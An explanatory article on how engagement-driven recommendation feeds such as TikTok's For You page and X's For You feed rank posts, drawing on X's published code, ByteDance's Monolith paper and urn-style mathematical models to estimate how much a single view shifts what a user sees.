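# Engagement-driven recommendation feeds and the effect of a single interaction on what users are shown

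## How a recommendation feed chooses posts and learns from users

A recommendation feed is a stream of posts that a social media company's software selects separately for each user. Examples include TikTok's For You page, Instagram Reels, YouTube Shorts and the For You tab on X (formerly Twitter). The software predicts what a user will do with each available post, ranks the posts by those predictions, and takes the user's response into account the next time. *Counting How the Seconds Count* (Masood, Kannan and colleagues, 2025) puts TikTok's audience at more than a billion people, who spend an average of nearly an hour a day on the app. Instagram has 2 billion daily users, according to Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026).

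Engagement is anything a user does with a post that the platform records, such as watching, liking, replying, sharing or pausing. Companies have larger aims, such as advertising revenue and users who keep coming back. But nobody can measure how a single post serves those aims, as the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan points out in *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Companies use engagement as a stand-in because they can record it for every post.

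### One request from start to finish

Suppose a user opens TikTok to watch cooking videos, and the app shows her a forty-second clip in which a woman describes the first symptoms of her multiple sclerosis. The user is healthy and has never looked for videos about illness, but she watches to the end, then swipes on without pressing anything. Soon the app needs more videos and requests them from the company's servers.

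The servers first gather candidate posts. Narayanan writes that a large platform has too many posts to examine each one for each user, so a fast, rough procedure cuts the number to a few hundred. This step doesn't have to rank them. On TikTok, the pool contains only videos that have passed an initial round of moderation.

A prediction model then estimates how likely this user is to take each of several actions on each candidate. TikTok's *Introduction to the TikTok recommendation system* lists many of these actions, including finishing the video, skipping it, watching for a certain time, liking, sharing, commenting, following the author and marking the video "Not interested". The model bases its estimates on the video's length, hashtags, soundtrack and time of posting, and on the user's region, language and device. It also uses her interaction history, the stored sequence of her recent actions,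 which now ends with her finishing a video about multiple sclerosis.

Roughly, the model bases its estimate on how similar users have behaved with similar posts. It commonly measures similarity with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent users and posts so that similar ones lie close together. A toy version needs only two numbers for each video, for how funny and how informative it is, and two for each user, for how much they care about each quality. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, which the software works out from behaviour without naming what they measure, so no engineer has to create a category called "worried about illness". If people who finish a clip about multiple sclerosis also tend to finish clips about lupus and brain tumours, the embeddings of those videos end up close together, and the embedding of a user who watches one may move closer to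 them all. How far a single view moves it is disputed.

Next the system combines the predictions for each post into a single ranking score, usually a weighted sum:

score = w₁ × P(finish) + w₂ × P(like) + w₃ × P(share) + …

Each P is the predicted probability of an action, and each w is an action weight, the number the company has assigned to that action. Suppose, with invented figures, that finishing has a weight of 1, a like 2 and a share 5. For a second clip about multiple sclerosis, the model predicts a 50% chance that the user finishes it, 1% that she likes it and 2% that she shares it. The score is 0.50 + 0.02 + 0.10, or 0.62. For a pasta recipe, the chances are 35%, 8% and 1%, which gives 0.35 + 0.16 + 0.05, or 0.56. The multiple sclerosis clip goes first, although she is eight times as likely to like the recipe.

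The company's staff set the weights, and nothing the user does changes them. Facebook's engineers gave a reshare thirty times the weight of a like in 2018 and cut the reshare's weight to 1.5 in 2020, according to leaked documents that Narayanan draws on. X has published code for its ranking system.

The highest-scoring posts still have to pass some filters. If two of the top videos are too alike, for instance because they use the same sound, TikTok replaces one of them. Other rules keep out videos by creators under 16 and ensure that some videos come from the user's region. The app then plays the selected videos, and the platform records how many seconds the user watched, whether they finished, and what they pressed.

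That record can affect later requests in two ways. It becomes part of her interaction history, so the unchanged model receives a different input and may return different predictions. It also becomes part of the data from all users that the company uses to train the model. Training adjusts the model parameters, the numbers that turn inputs into predictions, and her forty seconds are one training example among a vast number.

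### What the platform reads into behaviour

The user gave an implicit signal when she finished the clip, which is behaviour that the system treats as a sign of interest even though she did not mean it as one. Watch time, replays, pauses and quick skips usually count as implicit signals. An explicit signal is something she does to express a view of a post, such as pressing the heart on a recipe or choosing "Not interested".

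Researchers differ on whether a like is explicit or implicit feedback. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (Kaplan, Patel and colleagues, 2026) treats it as explicit, while *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (Li, Kuo and colleagues, 2025) treats it as implicit because the system still has to infer a preference from it. After interviewing 34 users of platforms such as Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, Li, Kuo and colleagues also proposed a category of "intentional implicit feedback". For example, a user might try to get more variety in her feed by swiping quickly past videos she would normally enjoy, but the platform receives an ordinary skip.

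Short-video feeds rely on implicit signals largely because of their screen layout. An older scrolling feed shows several posts at once, so the company cannot tell which one the user is reading. TikTok fills the screen with one video and plays it immediately. *Seeing Like an Algorithm* (Wei, 2020) argued that this layout, more than any advance in machine learning, explains why TikTok's recommendations work so well, because whatever the user does while a video plays, including leaving early, is information about that video alone. TikTok users also don't have to choose the next video, whereas users of the main YouTube site pick one from a page of thumbnails.

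As a result, the amount of data differs greatly between types of signal. *VK-LSVD* (Poslavsky, Dorn and colleagues, 2026) covers six months of activity by 10 million users on the short-video service of VK, a Russian social network. The dataset contains 40.8 billion user-video pairs, each with a watch time, but only 1.17 billion likes and 11.9 million dislikes. The average user has roughly 4,100 watch times, 117 likes and a little over one dislike, though a small group of heavy users accounts for most of the activity. A system that relied on dislikes alone would have almost no data about most people.

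In *How TikTok recommends videos #ForYou*, TikTok (2023) tells users that every new interaction helps the system learn, so the best way to curate their feed is to "simply use and enjoy the app". By that account, the user in the example was curating her feed when she watched the clip about multiple sclerosis, whether or not she knew it.

Watch time is plentiful but hard to interpret, because it depends on a video's length as well as the viewer's interest. A person may finish an eight-second joke before deciding whether it is funny, and leave a ten-minute lecture after four minutes that she valued. The joke scores higher on completion and the lecture on seconds watched. This distortion is called duration bias. Engineers have tried many corrections for it, and *Mend the Measurement Gap* (2026) treats behaviour in the feed as a set of noisy signs of a preference that nobody observes directly.

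A platform also needs to discover tastes that a user has not yet shown. Showing her more of what she already seems to like is called exploitation, and showing her something new to learn from her response is called exploration. Franziska Roesner, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, defined an exploration video for UW News (2024) as one with no link, such as a shared hashtag or creator, to anything the user has seen before. TikTok says that it mixes in videos outside a user's expressed interests. Narayanan's *TikTok's Secret Sauce* (2022) suggests that the company can do this because a viewer can skip a bad guess with one swipe. The first clip about multiple sclerosis may well have been exploration, while a second, sent because she finished the first, would be exploitation.

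If someone asked the user the next morning what she would like to see on TikTok, she might well say recipes. That answer is her reflective preference, which is what a person says they want to see after thinking about it, as opposed to what they watch in the moment. Platforms can collect such answers through surveys and use them in ranking. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024) summarises a workshop of 18 specialists from platforms and universities. The participants saw much unused potential in signals other than engagement, but named the quantity and quality of the data as obstacles.

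### From followed accounts to strangers' videos

Early social feeds did little of this. In the 2000s, people on Facebook and Twitter saw posts from accounts they had chosen, and neither site at first had a button for resharing posts. Resharing later let posts spread well beyond the author's own circle. By 2010 Facebook was ordering its feed with EdgeRank, a formula that engineers wrote by hand using the user's closeness to the poster, the type of post and its age. Machine learning soon replaced it. YouTube had ranked videos by the chance of a click, but switched to expected watch time in 2012 because ranking by clicks had filled the site with misleading thumbnails. Twitter introduced a feed ranked by predicted engagement instead of time in 2016, as did Instagram, where users were by then missing 70% of the posts in their feeds. Most of the posts considered for ranking, however, still came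 from people the user knew or followed.

TikTok, which reached the United States in 2018, built its main feed around users' interests instead of their acquaintances. Meta then added Reels to Instagram in 2020 and to Facebook in 2021, and YouTube added Shorts. In *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found that Americans spend only 17% of their time on Facebook, and 7% of their time on Instagram, looking at posts from friends. Most of their Instagram time goes to Reels, which come from accounts they do not follow. The court attributed the shift to competition from TikTok and other causes, including faster mobile networks, better recommendation software, outdated friend lists and a growing habit of sharing things in private messages. By July 2026, Meta was running every public Reel and feed post on Instagram through a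 large language model, which analyses features such as topic and tone for the ranking system to use.

### Three claims and the evidence that bears on them

Critics of these feeds often say that one watch, like or pause can change what comes next. For the user in the example, this would mean more videos about illness because of those forty seconds. The claim can be as modest as a change in the next few videos or as sweeping as a feed that still focuses on multiple sclerosis a month later.

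TikTok offers a "Not interested" button, filters for words and hashtags, and a way to refresh the whole feed, so the further complaint that users have no direct way to correct what the feed has inferred is not literally true there. It is harder to say whether these controls do what people expect and whether the effect lasts. Kaplan and colleagues use the word "relapse" for the return of a topic after a user who had signalled disinterest starts watching it again.

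The remaining claim is that short, distracting clips get more weight than users would give them on reflection. This claim combines duration bias, which is a measurement flaw, with the gap between what people watch and what they say they want, which would exist even if all videos were the same length.

Evidence on these points comes from very different kinds of work. Published code and engineering papers describe how a feed works, so they can establish which parts of it a single action can affect. Researchers use mathematical models to calculate how large and lasting the effect would be under stated assumptions. They also use automated test accounts, or sock puppets, which a program runs by a fixed rule, such as watching every cooking video and skipping the rest. These accounts are good for isolating the effect of one behaviour on a live platform. Donated viewing histories are records of videos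 shown and watched that real users download and give to researchers. They show the feeds of people with ordinary, inconsistent habits. Surveys are the most direct source on reflective preferences. Experiments that change the feed or its controls for randomly chosen users, and not for others, give the best evidence of what the change causes.

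## What published code and engineering papers show

The quickest effect of a view is a new entry in the user's interaction history, which changes neither the model parameters nor the action weights. A view can also change the parameters once the company trains on it, but it never changes the action weights. Engineers call both kinds of number "weights", which is partly why the common statement that a feed "updates its weights" every time somebody watches something is ambiguous.

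A new entry in a user's history can alter only that user's next batch of videos. Most model parameters are shared by all users, so changing them alters predictions for other people too. A new action weight can reorder everyone's feed at once, even if they have done nothing new.

### Two posts that change places

A feed can change even when all parameters and action weights stay the same. In an example with invented numbers, a platform predicts only two actions. A like has an action weight of 1, and a "dwell" (staying on a post for a long time) has a weight of 0.5.

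| | P(like) | P(dwell) | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.10 + 0.15 = 0.25 |
| Post B, before the long view | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.04 + 0.15 = 0.19 |
| Post B, after the long view | 0.04 | 0.50 | 0.04 + 0.25 = 0.29 |

At first, post A ranks above post B. The user then spends a long time on another post similar to B. The viewing history given to the model now ends with that long view, and the model's estimate of the probability that she will dwell on B rises from 0.30 to 0.50. B now ranks above A, although the company has not changed the action weights or retrained the model.

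B passes A only if the long view raises P(dwell) above 0.42. If it had raised P(dwell) only to 0.40, B would have scored 0.24 and stayed below A in the feed.

### How X turns a history into a ranked feed

X has published the code behind its For You feed in stages. On 20 January 2026 its engineers announced a release that used the same architecture as Grok, xAI's language model, according to SQ Magazine's *X open sources feed algorithm* (2026). Programmers could read this code but not run it, because it came without a trained model, according to Bessi's *xAI* (2026). A release on 15 May added a small demonstration model. On 13 August X added the action weights and the code it uses to train and run the full model, according to Antipov's *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (2026), an article for the Russian news site SecurityLab. Pensler's *Auf GitHub* reported that Keith Coleman, X's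 vice president of product, described the August release as the central code that fetches posts and ranks them for a particular user.

X's documentation, *X For You Feed Algorithm* (2026), describes the steps in building the feed as of May. When a user opens the feed, the server loads her recent actions and the list of accounts she follows. It then gathers candidate posts. A component called Thunder supplies recent posts from those accounts, and another called Phoenix searches the rest of X.

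Phoenix searches for posts by comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers. One network turns the user's features and action history into an embedding, and another turns each post into an embedding of the same length. The server multiplies the user's numbers by the corresponding numbers for each post, adds up the products and keeps the posts with the highest totals. In a simplified example with two numbers, for cooking and health, a user at (0.9, 0.2) would get a total of 0.74 with a recipe at (0.8, 0.1) and 0.27 with a post about illness at (0.1, 0.9). If one long look at a post about illness moved her to (0.7, 0.6), the totals would be nearly equal, at 0.62 and 0.61.

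A single interaction can therefore matter before ranking, by letting in posts that the search would otherwise have left out. But *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a detailed reading of the August code, found that Phoenix represents each user by combining their recent history with a learned embedding that persists. The more the search relies on that persistent embedding, the less one view can change the user's representation.

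Phoenix then estimates how the user will respond to each candidate post, using a transformer, the kind of neural network behind chatbots. A chatbot's transformer predicts the next word from the words before it, while X's predicts what the user will do with a post from the sequence of their past actions and the post itself. The May documentation lists 15 predictions, including a like, a reply, a repost, a dwell, a press on "Not interested", a block, a mute and a report. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* counts about sixty in the August code. The other candidates in a batch cannot affect a post's estimates.

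X's ranking score is a weighted sum of the predictions, like the one shown earlier. Foreground Digital's *X published the real rules of reach* (2026), a marketing agency's guide to the August release, lists the action weights. Antipov gives the same figures for the actions he covers.

| Predicted action | Action weight, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Share the post by copying its link | 20 |
| Reply, quote, or send by direct message | 5 each |
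| Follow the author | 4 |
| Share by the ordinary share function | 2 |
| Repost | 1 |
| Like | 0.5 |
| Click on the post | 0.4 |
| Open a link in the post | 0.2 |
| Open a photo or video | 0.05 each |
| Time on the post, per second | 0.004 |
| Visit the author's profile | 0 |
| Block the author | −31.2 |
| Press "Not interested" | −43.2 |
| Mute the author | −58.8 |
| Report the post | −234 |

### What the action weights do and don't measure

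X's system multiplies each weight by the probability that a particular viewer will act, and it doesn't count the likes or reports a post has already received. X's developers added a note to the code on 14 August to explain this, because soon after the release people on X had divided the weight for a report (234) by the weight for a like (0.5) and claimed that one report cancels 468 likes. According to the note, the probability of a report is on average more than a thousand times lower than that of a like. If a viewer has a 5% chance of liking a post and a 0.005% chance of reporting it, the like adds 0.025 to the score and the report subtracts about 0.012.

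The weights in the table apply to the model's estimates of what a user will do next, but they are also easy to misread as points for what she has already done. Hutchinson (2026), in *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies*, for example, gives them as points "per action". When a user likes a post, the formula does not add 0.5 to her taste for such posts, because the 0.5 applies to the model's estimate that she will like the next one. How much her like changes that estimate, and all the others, depends on the model parameters.

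An act with a tiny action weight may therefore still have a large effect on what a user sees. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* points out that 125 seconds of predicted viewing add as much to a post's score as a like predicted with certainty, if the model's output is in plain seconds. At that rate of 0.004 per second, a long view that raised the predicted time on similar posts by ten seconds would add only 0.04 to their scores. But the same view could also raise the estimated probability that the user will copy the link of such a post, and an increase of just 0.2 percentage points would add another 0.04. The long view enters the model as part of the user's history, and the weight on viewing time doesn't limit how much that history can change the model's predictions.

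Pressing "Not interested" lowers scores through the same formula. If pressing it on one post raised the predicted chance of another press on similar posts from 0.1% to 0.3%, their scores would fall by about 0.086, the same as if the predicted chance of a like fell by 17 percentage points. The action's high weight makes a strong response possible, but experiments would be needed to show whether a single press raises the prediction that much. According to Antipov, X counts a negative reaction for ranking only if the post reached that person in the home feed, and the reaction mainly affects recommendations to people who behave in similar ways.

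The code does show the size of the effect for blocking and muting. Before scoring anything, the server removes every post by an author the user has blocked or muted, and every post containing a word the user has muted. This removal doesn't depend on a prediction, so a single block or mute is enough to take those posts out of the feed.

### Steps that weaken or delay the effect

X adjusts the scores after adding them up, and several of the adjustments limit how much one act can change. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* lists a 0.75 multiplier for posts from accounts the user does not follow and for replies and reposts from accounts the user does follow. In the two-post example, if A were an original post from a followed account and B came from a stranger, B's score after the long view would be 0.29 × 0.75, or about 0.22, and A would still rank first with 0.25.

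Another adjustment spreads the feed across authors. X leaves the score of an author's top post alone, multiplies the next by 0.625, the one after by about 0.44, and so on down to a minimum of 0.25. The sequence follows a simple rule:

multiplier = 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5ⁿ

where n is the number of that author's posts already ranked higher. A further step trades some of the total score for variety by avoiding posts that are too similar to one another. If a user lingers on one post by a prolific author, then, these rules make it harder for that author or that subject to fill the next page.

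X's August code also allows for exploration. It can lift one recent post with fewer than 1,000 views, by an author with fewer than 1,000 followers, to around the fifteenth or sixteenth place in the feed. The rule does not look for subjects on which X lacks information about the viewer, although her response to the post may supply some.

After a fresh request, X's server stores up to 750 scored candidate posts for 180 seconds. If the user refreshes within that time and at least 500 of them are available, the server can reuse them instead of repeating the search and the predictions. A long view ten seconds before a refresh may therefore have no effect on the refreshed feed. The feed may still look different because X also filters out posts the user has already seen, so new posts alone don't show that the user's last action brought them.

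### What X has not released

The anonymous guide *What's missing* lists the parts that X left out in August, including Phoenix's trained parameters, the indexes it searches, and the code that builds each user's action history. Without that code, outsiders cannot tell how many actions the live model uses or which ones X records. A view might drop out of the sequence after an evening's scrolling or stay in it for months, so the public code is not enough to establish whether one act has a lasting effect.

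The missing parameters matter even more because of how X redesigned the system. Its engineers write that they have removed "every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics". In an older system, a programmer might have written a rule that raised an author's posts by some percentage after a user liked one, and anyone could have read that percentage in the code. In Phoenix, the trained parameters determine the response to a like. In the Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, the computational social scientist Gregor Wiedemann made a similar point about political bias. He said that earlier versions openly contained measurements concerning Elon Musk's posts and those of the two American parties, so the new code is less transparent than it first appears.

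Researchers can give the demonstration model that X released in May a history, add one long view and compare the predictions. But the model is small, with embeddings of 256 numbers and only two transformer layers, and *What changed*, another guide to the code, warns that the live systems and weights may differ. The size of the change in its predictions would therefore not show how large the effect is on X.

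The public code also lacks some live settings. In November X added labels for posts that fish for replies, shares or clicks, and in early December it began to check these labels when building a feed. According to X's description of the label for replies, the ranking ignores predicted replies to such posts. But the final switch for this rule is not in the public code, so Peter Mick could only guess in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* that the rule was active. Mick reads each release with the help of Anthropic's model Claude and is not connected with the official documentation.

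### Training on a view within minutes

X's code shows how an unchanged model can respond to a new entry in a user's history. A platform can also change the model itself soon after a user acts. *Monolith* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2022), a paper from ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok, describes a system that trains continuously on incoming user behaviour. At the time, platforms usually trained a model on a large batch of stored data and then put it into service, so it learned nothing from what users did afterwards. Liu and colleagues considered this a serious weakness, since a user's interests can shift from one minute to the next.

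When a user clicks or likes something, Monolith records the action in a queue. Another queue holds the features that described the user and the item at the time of the request. A program combines the action with its matching features into a training example. If the user acts days later, for instance by buying a product she saw earlier, the program can still find the original features in storage. A training machine uses the example to adjust its copy of the model parameters. At regular intervals, the system copies the changed parameters to the machines that choose what users see.

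Monolith's models take up several terabytes, so the system copies them in parts. Only a small share of users and items are active in any given minute, so it keeps a list of the embeddings that have changed and sends only those, about once a minute. Liu and colleagues calculate that 100,000 embeddings of 1,024 numbers each would come to about 400 megabytes. The other parameters, which make up the network that turns embeddings into predictions, change more slowly, and the system updates them once a day, when traffic is low.

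A user's embedding blurs the distinction between history and parameters, because it is a model parameter that represents one person. In a system like Monolith, finishing a clip about multiple sclerosis could change the user's embedding within minutes, while the network that processes it stays the same until the next day. The clip's embedding could change too, which might affect who else sees it. The paper reports how quickly these updates happen, but not how far one example moves an embedding.

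Some actions have no such effect. Liu and colleagues found that users and items that appear only a few times contribute little to the model's quality, so Monolith filters them out. An ID, the number that identifies a user or an item, must appear a minimum number of times before it gets an embedding, and a random filter excludes some more. A new user's first few views might therefore not affect any embedding of her own, although they could still enter her history. The system also deletes embeddings that have been inactive for a set period. It trains on only a sample of the cases in which a user did not respond, so a skip may never become a training example. It samples these cases because they vastly outnumber clicks and likes, and then corrects its predictions for the imbalance.

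Monolith gives each remaining ID its own embedding. Many systems save memory by making some IDs share an embedding, so training on one person's behaviour also changes the embedding used for someone else. Liu and colleagues tested the effect on MovieLens, a public set of 25 million film ratings, by reducing the number of separate user IDs from 162,541 to 149,970. The model with shared embeddings made less accurate predictions than the one without, and so did a model with shared embeddings that ByteDance tested in its own service.

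They also tested whether more frequent updates made a model more accurate. They trained a model on five days of data from a public dataset of responses to online advertisements, then simulated live updates over the next two days. Their measure of accuracy was AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen ad that somebody clicked above one that nobody clicked. The AUC was roughly 79.4% without updates, 79.66% with updates every five hours, 79.78% with hourly updates, and 79.80% with half-hourly updates. In a week-long test on one of ByteDance's live advertising models, continuous training improved the AUC by 14% to 18% over batch training.

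Both tests concern advertisements and average accuracy. They are good evidence that fresh data helps a company predict behaviour, but they provide little evidence about how much one person's feed changes after one view. Liu and colleagues also estimated that a machine failure every ten days would erase a day's feedback from about 15,000 of the service's 15 million daily users. They accepted the loss because it barely affected the quality of the model. An average over millions of people could stay the same even if each of those 15,000 received noticeably different recommendations.

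The paper establishes that by 2022 ByteDance could feed a user's action back into a live model within minutes. It does not show that TikTok's For You page worked this way then or does now. The paper mentions ranking short videos as one possible use, but the product it names is BytePlus Recommend, a service that ByteDance offers to other businesses.

### When the company changes the action weights

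Action weights change when the company decides to change them. Twitter published a set of weights in 2023, becoming the first major platform to release its engagement formula, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm*. The ranking model at the time predicted 15 kinds of engagement, according to *Engagement Weight Calculator*, an online guide to the code. Its companion guide, *How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works*, lists weights of 0.5 for a like, 13.5 for a reply, and 75 for a reply that the tweet's author then engaged with. *X just open sourced its algorithm* gives a weight of about −369 for a report.

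A reply on Twitter had 27 times the weight of a like, and a retweet had twice the weight of a like, so a reply had 13.5 times the weight of a retweet. *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, from CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, mistakenly values a reply at 27 retweets. By August 2026 X had reduced the weight of a reply to ten times that of a like. The comparison with the earlier weight is rough, because X had also replaced the prediction model, and the same weight can have a different effect on different predictions.

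Facebook began giving reshares a high weight in 2018, when it reorganised its feed around what it called "meaningful social interactions", and later cut that weight. A user whose habits stayed the same could have seen a different mix of posts after each change.

X now makes smaller changes far more often. Mick tracked the weight for "Not interested" from −43.2 in August to −47.52 in late September, −52.272 in mid-October, −53.07 in early November and −55.72 in early December. The penalty grew by 29% in under four months. But X had also raised the weight of a like, from 0.5 to 0.708, so the penalty fell from about 86 times the weight of a like to about 79 times. Whether the feed became more or less sensitive to predicted disinterest depends on which other actions the model predicted.

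Changes like these make it hard for users to judge the effect of their own behaviour. Someone who pressed "Not interested" in mid-October and then saw fewer posts of that kind might credit the button, even though X had just increased the penalty for everybody. To separate the two effects, a researcher has to compare accounts that used the feed during the same period and differed only in whether they pressed the button.

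A company can also use the weights to favour or disregard particular formats. X counts what it calls a quality view only for videos of at least ten seconds. By early December its formula included a prediction of whether the user would finish a video, but only for videos longer than thirty seconds, and with a weight of 0. X's published formula therefore gives very short clips no direct reward for being easy to finish. TikTok lists finishing a video among the actions it predicts, but outsiders can't infer the weight from that.

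### From a score to what the user sees

Even with a complete set of weights, a post's score alone would not determine its place in somebody's feed. The Knight First Amendment Institute's analysis of Twitter's 2023 code gives the example of the boost for paying subscribers, which multiplied the scores of their posts by two or four. The resulting gain in audience could have been less than double or more than fourfold, depending on the user and the tweet, although many readers assumed it would match the multiplier. A higher score matters only if it lifts a post past its competitors, and people's responses to the post then feed into later predictions. Only Twitter could have known the actual effect, and it would have had to run an experiment to find out.

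The published code and papers show several ways that one long view by a user can affect what that user is shown. It can bring in new candidate posts, change the predictions for them and, in a system like Monolith, change the user's embedding. The code and papers don't report how much a prediction would change after one view, how many posts would then change places, or how long the change would last.

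## Mathematical models of how far one interaction can move a feed

How far one view should move a prediction depends largely on how much data the system already has. Suppose a platform estimates the chance that a user will finish a video about illness. Statisticians often represent this estimate with a Beta distribution, Beta(a, b), where a and b act as counts of finished and skipped videos. The average estimate is a/(a + b), and each new video adds 1 to a if the user finishes it or to b if they skip it.

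| Tally before the video | Estimate | After one full watch | After one skip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 9) | 10% | 2/11, or 18.2% | 1/11, or 9.1% |
| Beta(100, 900) | 10% | 101/1,001, or 10.1% | 100/1,001, or 9.99% |

A full watch raises the estimate by (1 − m)/(n + 1), where m is the old estimate and n is the number of videos in the tally. With the longer tally, the user would have to finish 100 illness videos in a row to reach 18.2%. In both rows, a watch moves the estimate nine times as far as a skip, because the old estimate already put the chance of a skip at 90%. A user who regrets one watch therefore needs nine skips to bring the estimate back to 10%.

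The tally counts videos on one topic, so an old account can still be sensitive to a single interaction. The woman who finished a clip about multiple sclerosis may have watched thousands of recipes, but if she had hardly ever seen a video about illness, her tally for illness is small. Data on similar users can offset this sensitivity by giving the estimate a firm starting point before she has watched anything.

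The uncertainty of an estimate can also matter more than its average. In *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019) simulate several recommenders, including one that uses Thompson sampling. This method keeps a Beta distribution for each item, draws a random number from each, and shows the items with the highest draws. If the estimate for recipes is firmly 30%, a topic at Beta(1, 9) beats it in 4% of draws, rising to 15% after one full watch. A topic at Beta(100, 900) starts with the same 10% average but practically never wins, before or after the watch.

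These figures describe an ideal learner that gives every observation its proper weight. X's ranking model does not keep such a tally, and a neural network may respond more or less strongly to a new entry in the user's history than the ideal learner would.

### When past views decide what comes next

The Beta calculation leaves out that the feed chooses the videos. A topic that the feed doesn't show can't collect any more views. The simplest model of this loop is the Pólya urn. *A survey of random processes with reinforcement* (Pemantle, 2007) describes it along with many variants. The urn starts with one red ball and one black ball. Somebody draws a ball at random, puts it back with another ball of the same colour, and repeats this indefinitely. Applied to a feed, each ball stands for a past view, red for illness and black for recipes, and each draw is the next video. The model assumes that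 the user watches every video she is shown.

If the first draw is red, the urn holds two red balls and one black, so the red share rises from 1/2 to 2/3. The next draw is red with probability 2/3, which takes the share to 3/4, and black with probability 1/3, which takes it to 2/4. The average of the two outcomes is

2/3 × 3/4 + 1/3 × 2/4 = 2/3.

The same holds at every later step. With R red balls among N, the expected share after the next draw is (R + R/N)/(N + 1), which simplifies to R/N. Red balls are drawn exactly often enough, on average, to offset the dilution from added black balls. The expected share therefore stays at 2/3 instead of returning to 1/2 or rising further.

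If the urn starts with 100 balls of each colour, one red draw raises the expected long-run share of red only from 1/2 to 101/201, or about 50.2%, but this change is just as permanent as the large one.

The final share can be far from the expected one. Pemantle reports that an urn starting with one ball of each colour settles at a random share, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. If the first draw is red, red has a 75% chance of ending up in the majority. If the urn starts with 100 balls of each colour, the final share is nearly always between 40% and 60%.

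Averages over many users hide this spread. If a million users each started with one ball of each colour, their combined feeds would be about half illness and half recipes, although some users would see almost nothing but illness. *The Impact of Recommendation Systems on Opinion Dynamics* (Lanzetti, Dörfler and Pagan, 2023) reports a similar result in a model of opinions, where recommendations could distort individual opinions considerably while the distribution across the population looked unchanged.

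The urn also shows that viewing records alone may not reveal whether one video influenced later ones. Franchini (2025) notes in *The Urn of Hill, Lane and Sudderth* that an urn starting with one ball of each colour produces the same sequences, with the same probabilities, as a process without feedback. In that process, each user has a fixed taste for illness videos, chosen at random between 0 and 100%, and each video is picked independently according to that taste. In both processes, people whose first video is about illness go on to see illness videos two-thirds of the time on average, but the first video causes this only in the urn. A researcher can tell the two apart by assigning the first video instead of only observing it.

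Suppose now that the user, instead of watching everything, finishes 60% of the recipes she sees and 30% of the illness clips, and that the feed shows each topic in proportion to how many she has finished. Franchini's analysis of this kind of rule implies that the share of recipes among her finished videos tends to 100%, whichever topic came first. The number of illness clips she finishes keeps growing, but only roughly as the square root of the number of recipes she finishes. A difference in taste therefore eventually outweighs an accidental first view, but the feed becomes far more one-sided than her taste.

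### Lock-in

In the Pólya urn, a topic with twice as many past views gets twice as many future slots. A feed can respond more strongly to past views, up to the extreme of always showing the topic with the most views, where a topic that leads by one view fills every slot.

*The effect of Collaborative–Filtering based Recommendation Algorithms on Opinion Polarization* (Bellina, Castellano and colleagues, 2023) models the influence of past clicks with a single number, β. The chance that a user clicks on an item depends on past clicks, both her own and those of similar users, raised to the power β. The model's behaviour changes at β = 1. In simulations with 25 users and 25 items, a user clicked on all items equally often when β was 0.5, but on only one item when β was 5. If β is infinite and the system ignores other users, each user keeps clicking on the first item she happened to click.

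An urn with β = 2 illustrates the effect of one view. If it starts with one ball of each colour and the first draw is red, the next draw has a 4/5 chance of being red, because red now has a weight of 2² = 4 and black a weight of 1² = 1. If that draw is also red, the chance rises to 9/10. By a formula in Franchini's review, there is a 54% chance after the first red draw that every later draw is red, meaning the user never sees the other topic again. The chance that red eventually takes over, perhaps after a few black draws, works out at 88%.

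With 100 balls of each colour, one topic still takes over eventually, but a single red draw raises red's chance of being that topic only from 50% to about 55%. A narrow feed on an old account is therefore poor evidence that one view caused it, because strong reinforcement would have narrowed the feed anyway, and the view only slightly changed the odds of which topic would take over.

### Forgetting, exploration and diversity rules

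Unlike the urn, which never discards a ball, a feed may give old views less influence. If a view loses a tenth of its remaining influence with each new video, it keeps about half after seven videos and 12% (0.9²⁰) after 20.

Forgetting also keeps the feed sensitive to new views. With a factor of 0.9, the total weight of all views never exceeds that of ten new ones (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10). Each new view therefore makes up about a tenth of the total, whether the user joined five years ago or a few dozen videos ago. A factor of 0.99 raises the limit to 100 views, so one view moves the feed much less but keeps 82% of its influence after 20 videos.

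Whether the effect fades depends on what the user does next. Suppose the feed shows clips about illness in proportion to their share of the remembered views, and one watch has just raised that share from zero to 10%. A clip the user skips adds nothing to that share.

| What she does with later illness clips | Expected share after 20 more videos |
|---|---|
| Watches all of them | 10% |
| Watches half | 3.6% |
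| Skips all of them | 1.2% |

If she watches all of them, new views on average exactly replace those that drop out of the system's memory. But because that memory is so short, chance eventually pushes the share of illness content to either zero or 100%. About one user in ten ends up with a feed entirely about illness, and the other nine stop seeing the topic.

Exploration counteracts shifts in the feed without any help from the user. *The closed loop between opinion formation and personalised recommendations* (2018) models one user and a recommender that favours whichever option drew more interest. The less the recommender explores, the stronger this bias becomes and the further it shifts the user's average opinion. In urn models, even very slight exploration eventually erases an early lead. In Pemantle's example, each draw adds 1,000 balls of the colour drawn and one of the other colour,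 yet each colour's share always returns to 1/2 in the long run.

"Eventually" can be a very long time, however. In that example, the expected imbalance halves only after the number of draws has doubled about 500 times, so the early lead is permanent for any real user. If a feed picks one video in five at random and the rest based on viewing history, an early lead on a new account takes about 100 videos to halve. For a user with 100 past views of each topic, halving a lead takes over 6,000 videos, more than the average user of VK's short-video service watched in six months. Exploration at that rate would therefore protect new users much sooner than established ones, although a single view changes an established user's feed less.

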